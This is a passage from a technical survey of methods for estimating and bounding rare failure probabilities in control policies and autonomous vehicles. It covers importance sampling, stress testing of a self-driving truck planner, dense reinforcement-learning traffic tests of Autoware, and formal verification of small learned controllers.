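where f measures how close the run came to failure, γ is the failure threshold and β is 0.01. A run that reaches the threshold exactly scores 0.5, one that falls short by 0.01 scores 0.27, and one that falls short by 0.05 scores 0.007. A near miss therefore counts for more than a comfortable success.

The program also keeps a set of runs that should gradually come to resemble the real failures. In each round it simulates new runs from the current proposal and decides whether each one should replace an old one, using a rule called *Metropolis–Hastings*. It multiplies each run's weight by its smoothed score, and accepts the new run with probability

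min(1, new product / old product).

If the old product is 0.004 and the new one is 0.001, the new run has a 25% chance of entering the set. Using the weight here keeps the set from filling with the runs the proposal draws most often.

The program then adjusts the network to make the disturbances in the set more likely, and starts the next round. This fitting step heavily penalizes a proposal that gives low probability to any run in the set, so the proposal tends to cover every failure mode represented there. A failure mode that never enters the set has no effect on the fit.

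Every simulated run also goes into a separate record, whether or not the program accepted it into the set. The final estimate is the weighted average over that record, and it counts only real failures, without smoothing.

### Four systems and four methods

Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on four simulated systems.

| System | Controller | What the disturbances change | Steps | Failure probability |
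| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | Hand-written rules | Torque on the pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Car at a crosswalk | A formula for keeping a safe distance | The pedestrian's acceleration, and the position and speed that the car measures | 100 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Advice to climb or descend | The other aircraft's vertical speed | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
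| F-16 ground avoidance | Automatic recovery that levels the wings and pulls up | Measured orientation and rotation | 200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |

They compared it with plain Monte Carlo testing, a cross-entropy method whose proposal ignores the state, and PG-AIS, which uses reinforcement learning to train the proposal. Each method had 50,000 runs per estimate, including any used for learning, and they repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value, followed by its spread over the repeats. A negative error is an underestimate.

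| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Collision avoidance | F-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | −39 ± 99 | 15 ± 36 | 30 ± 55 | 39 ± 88 |
| Cross-entropy | −54 ± 5 | −22 ± 11 | −18 ± 50 | 63 ± 175 |
| PG-AIS | −41 ± 28 | −26 ± 55 | −91 ± 10 | −91 ± 45 |
| SPAIS | −4 ± 6 | −2 ± 13 | −5 ± 27 | 6 ± 10 |

The cross-entropy result for the pendulum closely resembles the two-sided gust case. The pendulum can fall left or right, but training produced a proposal that pushed it only one way, so the method found about half the failures. The ten estimates agreed to within a few percentage points, so repeating the experiment would probably have made a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

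SPAIS found falls in both directions because its proposal could depend on the pendulum's state, and it learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. In the F-16 test, SPAIS learned to delay the recovery by corrupting the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which an engineer could find useful even without the failure probability.

SPAIS clearly did best overall, but Delecki and colleagues overstate one comparison. They conclude that its variance is at least two times lower than the other methods', using the average size of the error as the measure. For collision avoidance, that error is 18% for SPAIS and 26% for cross-entropy, a ratio of only 1.4. The "true" values are also estimates, taken from ten million plain runs. That many runs would contain about 196 pendulum failures, so the pendulum's reference value has a relative error of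 about 7%, and SPAIS's 4% error is too small to distinguish from an error in the reference.

### Using the method on a trained policy

None of these four controllers is a deep reinforcement learning policy, but the method still applies to such policies because the controller cancels out of the weight. The tester only has to run the policy in a simulator, choose the disturbances and read the state.

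How well it would work is less certain. The states in these tests contain at most 13 numbers, such as positions and speeds. A policy that uses camera images or remembers earlier observations may fail for reasons that such a short list leaves out. A neural network may also fail in many small, scattered regions, which a smooth proposal could easily miss.

The Go2 robot dog study by He and colleagues is one example of importance sampling on a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their method also multiplied weights over time, and a guard on the accumulated weight could switch the program back to ordinary sampling. The failures were not extremely rare, since the same 120,000 runs with ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures for the original policy and 18 for the improved one. The resulting failure-rate estimates would have had relative errors of about 15% and 24%. When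 ordinary sampling is this close to adequate, it is a good check on the weighted estimate.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel* methods, also known as subset simulation or splitting, break one rare event into several common ones. In the one-sided gust example, a tenth of gusts exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, a tenth of those exceed 3.09, and a tenth of those exceed 3.72. Of the gusts above 3.72, 31.7% exceed 4. Multiplying gives

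μ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

At each level the program starts from the draws that reached it, changes them slightly at random and keeps the changed versions that are still above the level. If the draws at each level were independent, a 10% relative error would take about 19,000 draws. That is more than a well-placed proposal needs, but the tester does not have to guess where to centre one. In practice the draws are not independent, because each is a changed version of an earlier one. If the draws kept early on all lie on one side, the later ones probably will too. In the two-region problem of Arief and colleagues, multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low.

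*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard thresholds with a gradually increasing preference for dangerous runs. The method moves runs towards failure using the gradient of the safety score, which gives the direction in which conditions get worse. The method also trains neural networks to reshape the distributions at neighbouring stages so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

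Their tests included neural network controllers, which the SPAIS tests did not. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials. All three methods were allowed the same number of simulator calls. For the two racing drivers, the figures include only the spread between trials, because the true values were uncertain.

| Test | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
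| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Landing a rocket (first design) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

MountainCar is a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that a neural network controller for the car succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failure region was very irregular, and ordinary splitting did worse there than plain Monte Carlo.

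The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first scored a disastrous 150 or less about 2.6 times as often. Even the best method had a typical error of 35–48% on these drivers, which is small enough to compare their orders of magnitude but too large to verify a tight limit.

More recent work has focused on finding several failure modes at once. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine the stages of subset simulation with several normal proposal distributions, each with its own centre and spread. At each stage, the algorithm assigns each of the most dangerous draws to the nearest proposal and updates every proposal by the cross-entropy method. The weights compare each draw with the mixture of all the proposals, which helps keep the proposals from concentrating in the same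 region.

On a test function with four failure regions, the method found all four, while a rival method based on cross-entropy found two. It needed enough proposals to do this. With 200 draws per proposal in each round, the typical error was 34% with two proposals, 4.5% with four and 3.5% with six. A tester who doesn't know how many failure modes a policy has can't be sure how many proposals are enough, but starting with too many seems safer than too few.

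Helal and Elvira also show that estimates can be badly wrong when there are many random inputs. In a test with 80 inputs, an older subset method estimated a failure probability of 5.56 × 10⁻¹² when the true value was 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low by a factor of about 40 million. Their own method was within about 10% of the true value. But all their tests used mathematical formulas in place of controllers. The 80-input formula had only one failure region and far fewer inputs than the F-16 test, which has 1,200 disturbance values per run.

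### A guarantee for weighted results

The Clopper–Pearson bound requires every result to be either 0 or 1, so it does not apply to weighted results. An ordinary error bar is no substitute, because it reflects only the weights drawn in the test, and no finite test could rule out an unseen draw with a weight of 26 billion.

A *defensive mixture* limits the weights. The tester takes a fraction α of the draws from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary operating distribution p. The mixture's density is at least (1 − α)p everywhere, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half the draws are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2.

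Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive a bound that holds for any finite number of independent runs. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. A good proposal makes V small, and the bound then tightens faster than a plain test's would.

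One test of the importance-sampling bound used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, at 99.9999% confidence, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the ordinary binomial bound was 0.0143. The true failure probability was about 0.0137, so importance sampling removed most of the gap between the binomial bound and the true value. The other test, a car braking behind another car, had a failure probability of 0.00845. Both systems fail roughly once in 100 runs, and plain testing would have found thousands of quadrotor failures, so the results do not show that the bound is useful for rare failures.

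Its last term suggests that it would not be. With 50,000 runs, 95% confidence and half the draws ordinary, that term alone is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 17 times the pendulum's failure probability, and it remains even if no run fails. A plain test with no failures in 50,000 runs would give a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) covers proposals learned from earlier samples, as in SPAIS. Its bounds separate the error due to a limited number of test draws from the error due to a poorly fitted proposal, and help in choosing how much of a defensive distribution to mix in. But the bounds assume that the earlier samples approximately follow the distribution the proposal is meant to match. For rare failures, this means that the sampler has already found the important failure modes in roughly the right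 proportions, which a tester would still want to establish.

### What a missed mode leaves unproven

Better formulas cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a policy has a failure mode with ordinary probability m, in a region that the learned proposal never samples. Only the ordinary draws can find it, and the tester needs about 3/m of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the same number as in a plain test. If half of 50,000 draws are ordinary, the tester can rule out only missed modes with a probability above about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, six times the pendulum's entire failure probability. For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, importance sampling could measure the known failures with relatively few runs, but ruling out unknown ones would still take billions.

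A tester can do better by making an assumption about where failures lie. Arief and colleagues assume that if a combination of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes one. Each safe run therefore rules out every milder combination, and their method can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from the combinations that remain. The assumption is reasonable for a car following another car that brakes harder and harder, but doubtful for learned policies in general. For example, the SafetyCar policy passed its acceptance test only when its commands were delayed.

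Without such an assumption, the tester can still search for failures for the proposal to cover, using methods such as adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling, which *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies to a self-driving truck. Running several estimators from different starting points also helps, although they can all miss the same mode. In a driving example where Arief and colleagues did not know the true value, two methods gave stable estimates that were recognizable as too low only because other methods gave higher ones.

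Even an estimate that covers every mode depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances, especially in its tails. If real gusts in the one-sided example have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the drone's failure probability more than quadruples, from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Ordinary flights could easily fail to reveal a difference that small. Sinha and colleagues assume the operating distribution is known and warn that a mismatch with reality could lead to overconfidence.

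For a system like the pendulum, a tester could therefore report two numbers. The tester might use weighted runs to estimate the probability of the known kinds of failure at 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a small error. If 25,000 separate ordinary runs all succeeded, the upper limit on the probability of any kind of failure would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence. The first number is more useful for comparing two versions of the controller, but only the second covers kinds of failure that nobody has found.

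## Searching for crashes in a commercial self-driving truck

A test in which nothing fails gives developers an upper bound on the failure probability but no crash to learn from, so they can also search for crashes deliberately. Hailey Warner and colleagues at Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a company that develops self-driving trucks, did this in their July 2026 study, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a commercial truck's planner, the software that decides where the truck drives. The planner is a conventional one that generates possible paths, chooses one using a hierarchy of rules, and then adjusts it for safety and comfort. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a program that gives the planner false information to make the truck crash.

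### A false position for the vehicle ahead

In the simulated scenario, the truck is driving on a highway when another vehicle cuts into its lane. At every time step, the test program adds an error to the position of the nearest vehicle before the planner receives it. The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance:

σ_x = 0.02x + 1 along the road,

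σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2 across the road,

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction. If these distances are in metres, a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side has typical errors of 2 metres along the road and 22 centimetres across it.

Warner and colleagues treat the distribution of these errors as the worst that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the errors on a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This avoids expensive measurements, but the distribution limits only how large the errors are, not how long they last. If errors at different time steps are independent, the chance that 20 in a row fall at least one standard deviation to the left is about 10⁻¹⁶. A camera knocked slightly out of alignment could produce errors like that on every trip,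 even though no single error would look unusual.

### An attacker that prefers likely errors

The attacker learns by *adaptive stress testing*, which searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that a search for just any crash will nearly always succeed, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and that developers learn little from the result. Lee's team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers.

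In the truck study, the attacker chooses a position error *a* at each time step and receives a reward of

- log p(a) while the run continues, where p(a) is the probability density of that error
- 0 when the truck collides
- −α − c × d_min if the run ends without a collision, where d_min is the closest the truck came to another vehicle.

In the main experiments, α was 5,000 and c was 1,000, so a run would end with a penalty of 8,000 if the truck's closest distance was 3 metres and 6,000 if it was 1 metre. This difference guides the attacker before it has caused any crashes. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a collision, the most likely sequence of errors gets the highest total.

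In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that once the search finds the most likely failure, no other failure can be more likely. This limits the probability of each failure but not their total probability, since a thousand slightly less likely failures could together be far more probable. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search may also settle on a failure that is the most likely of its kind but not the most likely overall. In one example, they apply the method to a neural network that learned to balance a pole through reinforcement learning, so developers can search for failures in learned policies in the same way.

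### Closing in on many kinds of failure

Warner and colleagues also used *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A diffusion model, the type of neural network used in many image generators, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step until they resemble its training data. Here the model produces a whole sequence of position errors at once.

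Suppose the program runs 500 simulations with ordinary errors, and in the most dangerous 30% the truck comes within 12 metres of the other vehicle. The program trains the model on those 150 error sequences, each labelled with its closest distance. It then uses the model to generate new sequences meant to produce closest distances between 0 and 12 metres, and simulates them to measure how close the truck actually comes. If the most dangerous 30% of the new runs come within 5 metres, then 5 metres becomes the new threshold. The program retrains the model on all sequences so far that meet this threshold, and repeats the process until the threshold corresponds to a collision.

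Keeping many sequences at each stage helps the diffusion model learn different ways to fail. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues compared the model with stress testing on a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. As a reference, they collected 1,000 misses from two billion ordinary runs. Stress testing caused misses more often but found a much narrower range of them. It made the lander miss in 91% of runs, but those misses closely matched only 3% of the reference misses. The diffusion model made the lander miss in 67% of runs, and those misses closely matched 88% of the reference misses.

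### What the attacks on the truck found

Warner and colleagues trained each attacker on 1,000 simulated runs and evaluated it on 300 more. They also ran 2,000 simulations with ordinary random errors.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
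| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The planner performed much better than the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that researchers often use as a test driver. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of Monte Carlo runs.

Stress testing found collisions with little computation, but it used very unlikely errors. Each unit of log-probability is a factor of about 2.7, so a gap of nearly 1,400 is enormous, although the exact factor means little because the totals also depend on how long each run lasted before the collision. The diffusion model's errors were about as likely as ordinary ones, but that doesn't make such collisions common. If ordinary errors caused collisions 3% of the time, the 2,000 Monte Carlo runs would have contained about 60.

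The diffusion model's low success rate may be due to its small training budget. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. A commercial truck simulation takes about 47 seconds per run, so even 1,000 runs are fairly slow. In other simulated driving scenarios, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a failure rate as high as 21.34%.

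### Which collisions the truck could have avoided

The diffusion model caused nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classify four as physically unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have needed to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, which it cannot do. They attribute the other five to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

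Some of the four collisions labelled "unavoidable" may have been avoidable if the truck had responded sooner. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds about 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required braking passed the 7 m/s² limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A truck closing at 10.7 m/s, roughly the typical impact speed in these runs, has a gap of 16 metres when it is 1.5 seconds from a collision. Braking immediately at 3.6 m/s² would then be enough to avoid the collision.

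Calling the other five "planner failures" is also a simplification, because the planner was using inaccurate position data. A developer could fix these failures by having the planner keep a larger gap or by requiring more accurate sensors.

### Grouping the failures

Hundreds of separate error sequences are of little use to a developer, so Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns using *principal component analysis* (PCA). A sequence of 100 time steps contains 200 numbers, because each step has one error along the road and one across it. PCA finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation among the sequences, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. A few scores, one for each pattern, can then approximately describe each sequence.

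They applied this to 300 failures from stress testing and found three clusters. They then converted a typical set of scores from each cluster back into position errors to get what they call an "eigenfailure", a general version of the attack. The eigenfailures caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained attacker also caused a collision in all 100 runs when they moved the cut-in 5 metres closer, and in all 100 when they moved it 5 metres further away.

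This is a useful way to reproduce a fault, but it doesn't show that errors along the road influence the outcome more than errors across it, as Warner and colleagues conclude. They infer this because errors along the road varied more between failures. But PCA measures how much the failures differ from one another, and an error that every crash needed would hardly vary. They also report that a leftward error is necessary to cause a collision, which suggests that errors across the road matter a great deal. Running the attack with errors in only one direction at a time would be a better test.

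The three clusters also partly reflect attacker behavior that did not contribute to the crashes, such as often pushing the perceived position to the right before a collision. The diffusion model's nine collisions would be more relevant to real driving, but they are too few to divide into reliable groups.

### Why neither percentage is a crash rate

The 94.6% figure measures how well the attacker learned. During preliminary tuning, an attacker with a learning rate of 0.0003 caused collisions in 96% of its training runs, while one with a learning rate of 0.001, facing the same truck, caused them in only 3%.

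The program selected errors to bring the truck close to a collision, so the 3.1% figure isn't a crash rate either. The study's title includes "importance sampling", but Warner and colleagues report no weighted estimate that would convert either percentage into a crash rate under ordinary errors.

Only the 2,000 Monte Carlo runs give direct evidence of how often failures occur. None ended in a collision, so the failure probability is at most about 0.15% per cut-in, at 95% confidence. This limit is weak because if a truck met one such cut-in every 100 miles, it could still have a collision every 67,000 miles from this cause alone. The limit also depends on the assumed errors and covers only this scenario.

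Lowering the limit to one in a million per cut-in would be affordable. It would require three million runs with no collisions, which would take about 39,000 machine-hours and cost about $47,000 at the study's speed and cloud price.

### Turning staged crashes into a rate

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan also estimated a crash rate. They trained the surrounding traffic to challenge a self-driving car. Most vehicles drove normally, following patterns from recorded human driving. At dangerous moments, a neural network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a hostile move, such as cutting in sharply.

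Most driving contains no such moments, so ordinary reinforcement learning has little to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. The 2023 study addressed it by deleting the uneventful time steps from the training data and joining up the dangerous ones, hence the name *dense* reinforcement learning. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

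For the crash-rate estimate, the network had a different goal from the truck's attacker. Its reward was

r = −(1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0) × W × W_b,

where W is the importance weight of the run under the traffic policy that the network is learning, and W_b is its weight under the fixed policy that generates the training data. Runs without a crash score 0, so it may seem that the network should learn to avoid crashes. But the fixed policy determines which crashes appear in the data. The network can only reduce the penalty by making those crashes more likely under its own policy, which lowers W. It learns to stage crashes in proportions that make the weighted estimate more precise.

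In a simulated two-lane highway test, the car crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs with the trained traffic and 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ with normal traffic. Each crash with the trained traffic therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, Feng, Sun and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up was similar for a second simulated car, without retraining the traffic. These figures count only test runs and exclude the computation used to train the network.

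The researchers checked the weighted estimate against 234 million simulated runs in normal traffic. This is much better validation than most rare-event methods get, but at the measured rate those runs would have contained only about 37 crashes. The reference crash rate was therefore uncertain by about 27% at 90% confidence, and the check on each type of crash was even weaker.

They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two closed tracks. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so the staged collisions damaged nothing. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many.

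### A thousand times the human crash rate

In October 2026, members of the same group published a wider assessment of a newer version of Autoware. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and the results in *Part II*. They adjusted the traffic with a method from *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which relies on a hand-designed measure of danger rather than a trained network.

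Liu and colleagues used about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track to estimate that Autoware crashes 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 332 miles. The average human driver in Michigan crashes about 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, roughly a thousandth as often.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, explain that if simulated vehicles keep unrealistic distances from one another, the test may underestimate the crash rate. Liu and colleagues therefore made the simulated drivers occasionally overlook nearby vehicles, and adjusted how often this happened until the crashes resembled real ones. The simulated crash rate for human drivers was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, very close to Michigan's. This shows that the calibration worked, but a match with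 data not used in the tuning would be stronger evidence that the simulation is realistic.

Autoware also received the exact positions of all surrounding vehicles. Because the test left out perception errors, even a thousandfold difference from human drivers could understate Autoware's crash rate on real roads. The truck study did include false positions, but it tested only one manoeuvre by one other vehicle.

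### When to search and when to estimate

Searching for crashes is most useful while developers can still change the system. A single realistic crash may be enough to justify a fix, even if they don't know exactly how often it would happen. The error model can also be rough, because engineers can judge whether each crash is plausible. After a software update, developers can use a version of stress testing that Lee and colleagues designed to find conditions in which the new system fails and the old one does not.

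A search that finds no crashes is hard to interpret, because the attacker may have learned badly, as it did in the truck test at one learning rate. To show that a failure probability is below a required limit, a developer needs an estimate of that probability or an upper bound on it, based on a realistic distribution of operating conditions. The developer needs the same information to decide whether a fix that prevents one kind of crash has made another more common.

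*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method for estimating the failure probability will also find individual failures, including the most likely one. In the Michigan tests, for example, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

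Besides estimating a crash rate, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, such as turning left across traffic, and it passed six. The skills test is more like a search, because it concentrates on difficult cases and a single collision means a fail. A pass comes with a stated confidence level, but in *Part I* that level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The roundabout fault is a reason to doubt that assumption, since it appeared only when the two vehicles were in a very specific relative position.

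## Proving an upper bound on failure

A test or a crash search can miss any kind of failure that doesn't occur in its runs. A program can instead calculate what the policy could do from every state in a region at once. The resulting upper bound on the failure probability needs no confidence level because, unlike a bound from statistical model checking, it doesn't depend on a sample. But the calculation requires equations for how the machine and its surroundings behave, and so far it works well only for small systems.

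### From a network's weights to its actions

Suppose a drone is hovering d metres from a tree, and its policy pushes it away from the tree whenever the score

s = ReLU(d) − 0.8 × ReLU(d − 1)

is positive. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For distances between 1 and 3 metres, the first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1.6. The score must therefore lie between 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and 3 − 0 = 3, which doesn't settle whether the drone always pushes.

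The true range is only 1.0 to 1.4. The calculated range is too wide because it combines the smallest first term, which occurs at 1 metre, with the largest second term, which occurs at 3 metres. Splitting the region at 2 metres gives a score of at least 0.2 in the nearer half and at least 0.4 in the farther half, so the drone pushes throughout. Computing bounds and then splitting any region where they are inconclusive is called *branch and bound*.

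Real networks contain hundreds or thousands of such terms. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading program for this work. The program encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which keeps track of how the terms depend on the same input. It can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor.

### Three regions and two steps

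Once a program has determined which action the policy takes in each region, it can calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this with an algorithm called MOSAIC. Its inputs are the policy, equations for the machine's motion, a set of failure states, and a *fault model*, which gives the probability that a command goes wrong.

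Suppose each push moves the drone 0.5 metres away from the tree, but one command in ten fails at random and the wind then carries the drone 0.6 metres closer. Coming within 1 metre of the tree counts as a failure. A very small model of this has three regions:

| Starting region | If the push works (90%) | If the command fails (10%) | Bound for one step | Bound for two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
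| Far: 2 metres or more | Far | Far or near | 0 | 0.01 |
| Near: 1 to 2 metres | Far or near | Near or failure | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Failure: under 1 metre | – | – | 1 | 1 |

A drone that starts in the near region and loses a command ends up between 0.4 and 1.4 metres from the tree. The model doesn't record where in the region the drone started, so the calculation assumes the worst outcome, which is a failure. If the push works, the drone may still be in the near region with one step left, where the bound is 0.1. The two-step bound is therefore

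0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

From the far region, the drone has to lose two commands to fail, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

This kind of model is a *Markov decision process*, in which each state has a set of choices and each choice leads to new states with known probabilities. Here, the choices represent the places within a region where the drone might be. A *probabilistic model checker* computes the greatest probability of reaching a failure state within k steps. Bacci and Parker prove that this value is never lower than the true probability.

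The bound can be much higher than the true probability, though. A drone that starts 1.05 metres from the tree does have a 19% chance of failing within two steps, but one that starts at 1.8 metres fails only if it loses both commands, which has a probability of 1%. Splitting the near region at 1.6 metres lowers the bound for the outer part to 1%. MOSAIC similarly splits starting regions that have high bounds and recalculates. It also creates new regions as it follows the system forward, which is more precise than reusing three fixed ones but makes the model grow quickly.

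### Seven steps of a pendulum

Bacci and Parker applied MOSAIC to policies that balance a pendulum and a cartpole. They trained the policies with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. In the fault model, each command had a 20% chance of executing twice.

The longest reported horizon is seven steps. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 states after refinement and took roughly 50 minutes, while the cartpole model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. Each starting region has its own bound. The bound was exactly zero for some of the pendulum's starting regions and close to zero over large parts of the cartpole's starting region.

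At the usual step lengths for these tasks, seven steps last only 0.35 seconds for the pendulum and 0.14 seconds for the cartpole, while training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. A policy that always dropped the pole after half a second could still get a perfect result over seven steps.

Their follow-up work covers policies that choose actions at random. A policy of this kind might push left with a probability of 0.6 at one point in a region and 0.8 at another. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action in each region, and the model checker uses whichever values within those limits make failure most likely. They trained three policies with PPO and bounded each one using several versions of the method:

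| Task | Steps | Lowest bound | Time | Highest bound | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 33 min | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Following another car without hitting it | 7 | 0.031 | 152 min | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 min | 0.057 | 71 min |

Every bound in the table is valid, so the lowest is the one to use. The ball policy provably never fails within 20 steps, yet one version of the analysis gave it a bound of 0.63. That version enclosed states in rectangles instead of octagons and, to save time, merged new regions into larger ones it had already visited. Rectangles without the merging gave 0.006. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous.

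The proof limits the pendulum's failure probability to 5.7% for every starting state in the range, including the worst one. A tester could support the same limit at 95% confidence with 52 six-step runs without a failure, which take almost no time to simulate, but only for the average over random starting states.

### Why the bounds get looser

In the drone example, the bound for the near region rises to 0.27 after three steps and 0.88 after 20. The true probability from the worst starting point is only 0.19 after three steps and about 0.20 after 20, because a drone that survives its first few steps is usually well clear of the tree. The three-region model loses this information, so at every step the drone could be back at the dangerous edge of the near region as far as the bound is concerned.

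The same thing happens when a program encloses moving states in boxes. If a square of possible states rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the new box rotates by 45 degrees at the next step, the area doubles again, and after 20 such steps the box is about a million times too large.

Smaller regions reduce the error, but their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten gives 100 regions for a pendulum with two dimensions, 10,000 for a cartpole with four and a trillion for a quadrotor with 12. At MOSAIC's rate of about 75 pendulum states a second, a trillion would take more than 400 years. Random testing doesn't have this problem, since 2,995 runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability however many dimensions the system has.

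### An underwater robot and its docking cage

One way to make the problem smaller is to prove properties of individual trajectories and combine the results statistically. Dong and colleagues did this for a BlueROV2, an underwater robot that had learned to steer itself into a docking cage.

For each starting position, *reachability analysis* computes a set containing every state the robot could be in at each step. The calculation begins with a small box around the measured position to allow for sensor errors. It represents each quantity as a polynomial plus an error interval, which follows the motion more closely than a plain box. If the tube of possible paths never touches the cage walls, the docking is safe from every point in the starting box. If the tube touches a wall, the start counts as unsafe, even though the robot might not hit it.

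The existing tool POLAR took an average of 128.5 seconds per check. Dong and colleagues reduced this to 6.7 seconds by noticing that most ReLUs need no approximation. A ReLU outputs exactly zero when its whole input range is negative and returns its input unchanged when the whole range is positive. Their version also gave narrower tubes, whereas POLAR's errors grew so quickly that almost every start appeared unsafe.

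They then weight each result by how often the robot is likely to start there:

failure probability ≈ Σ (share of missions starting in region i) × (failure probability from region i).

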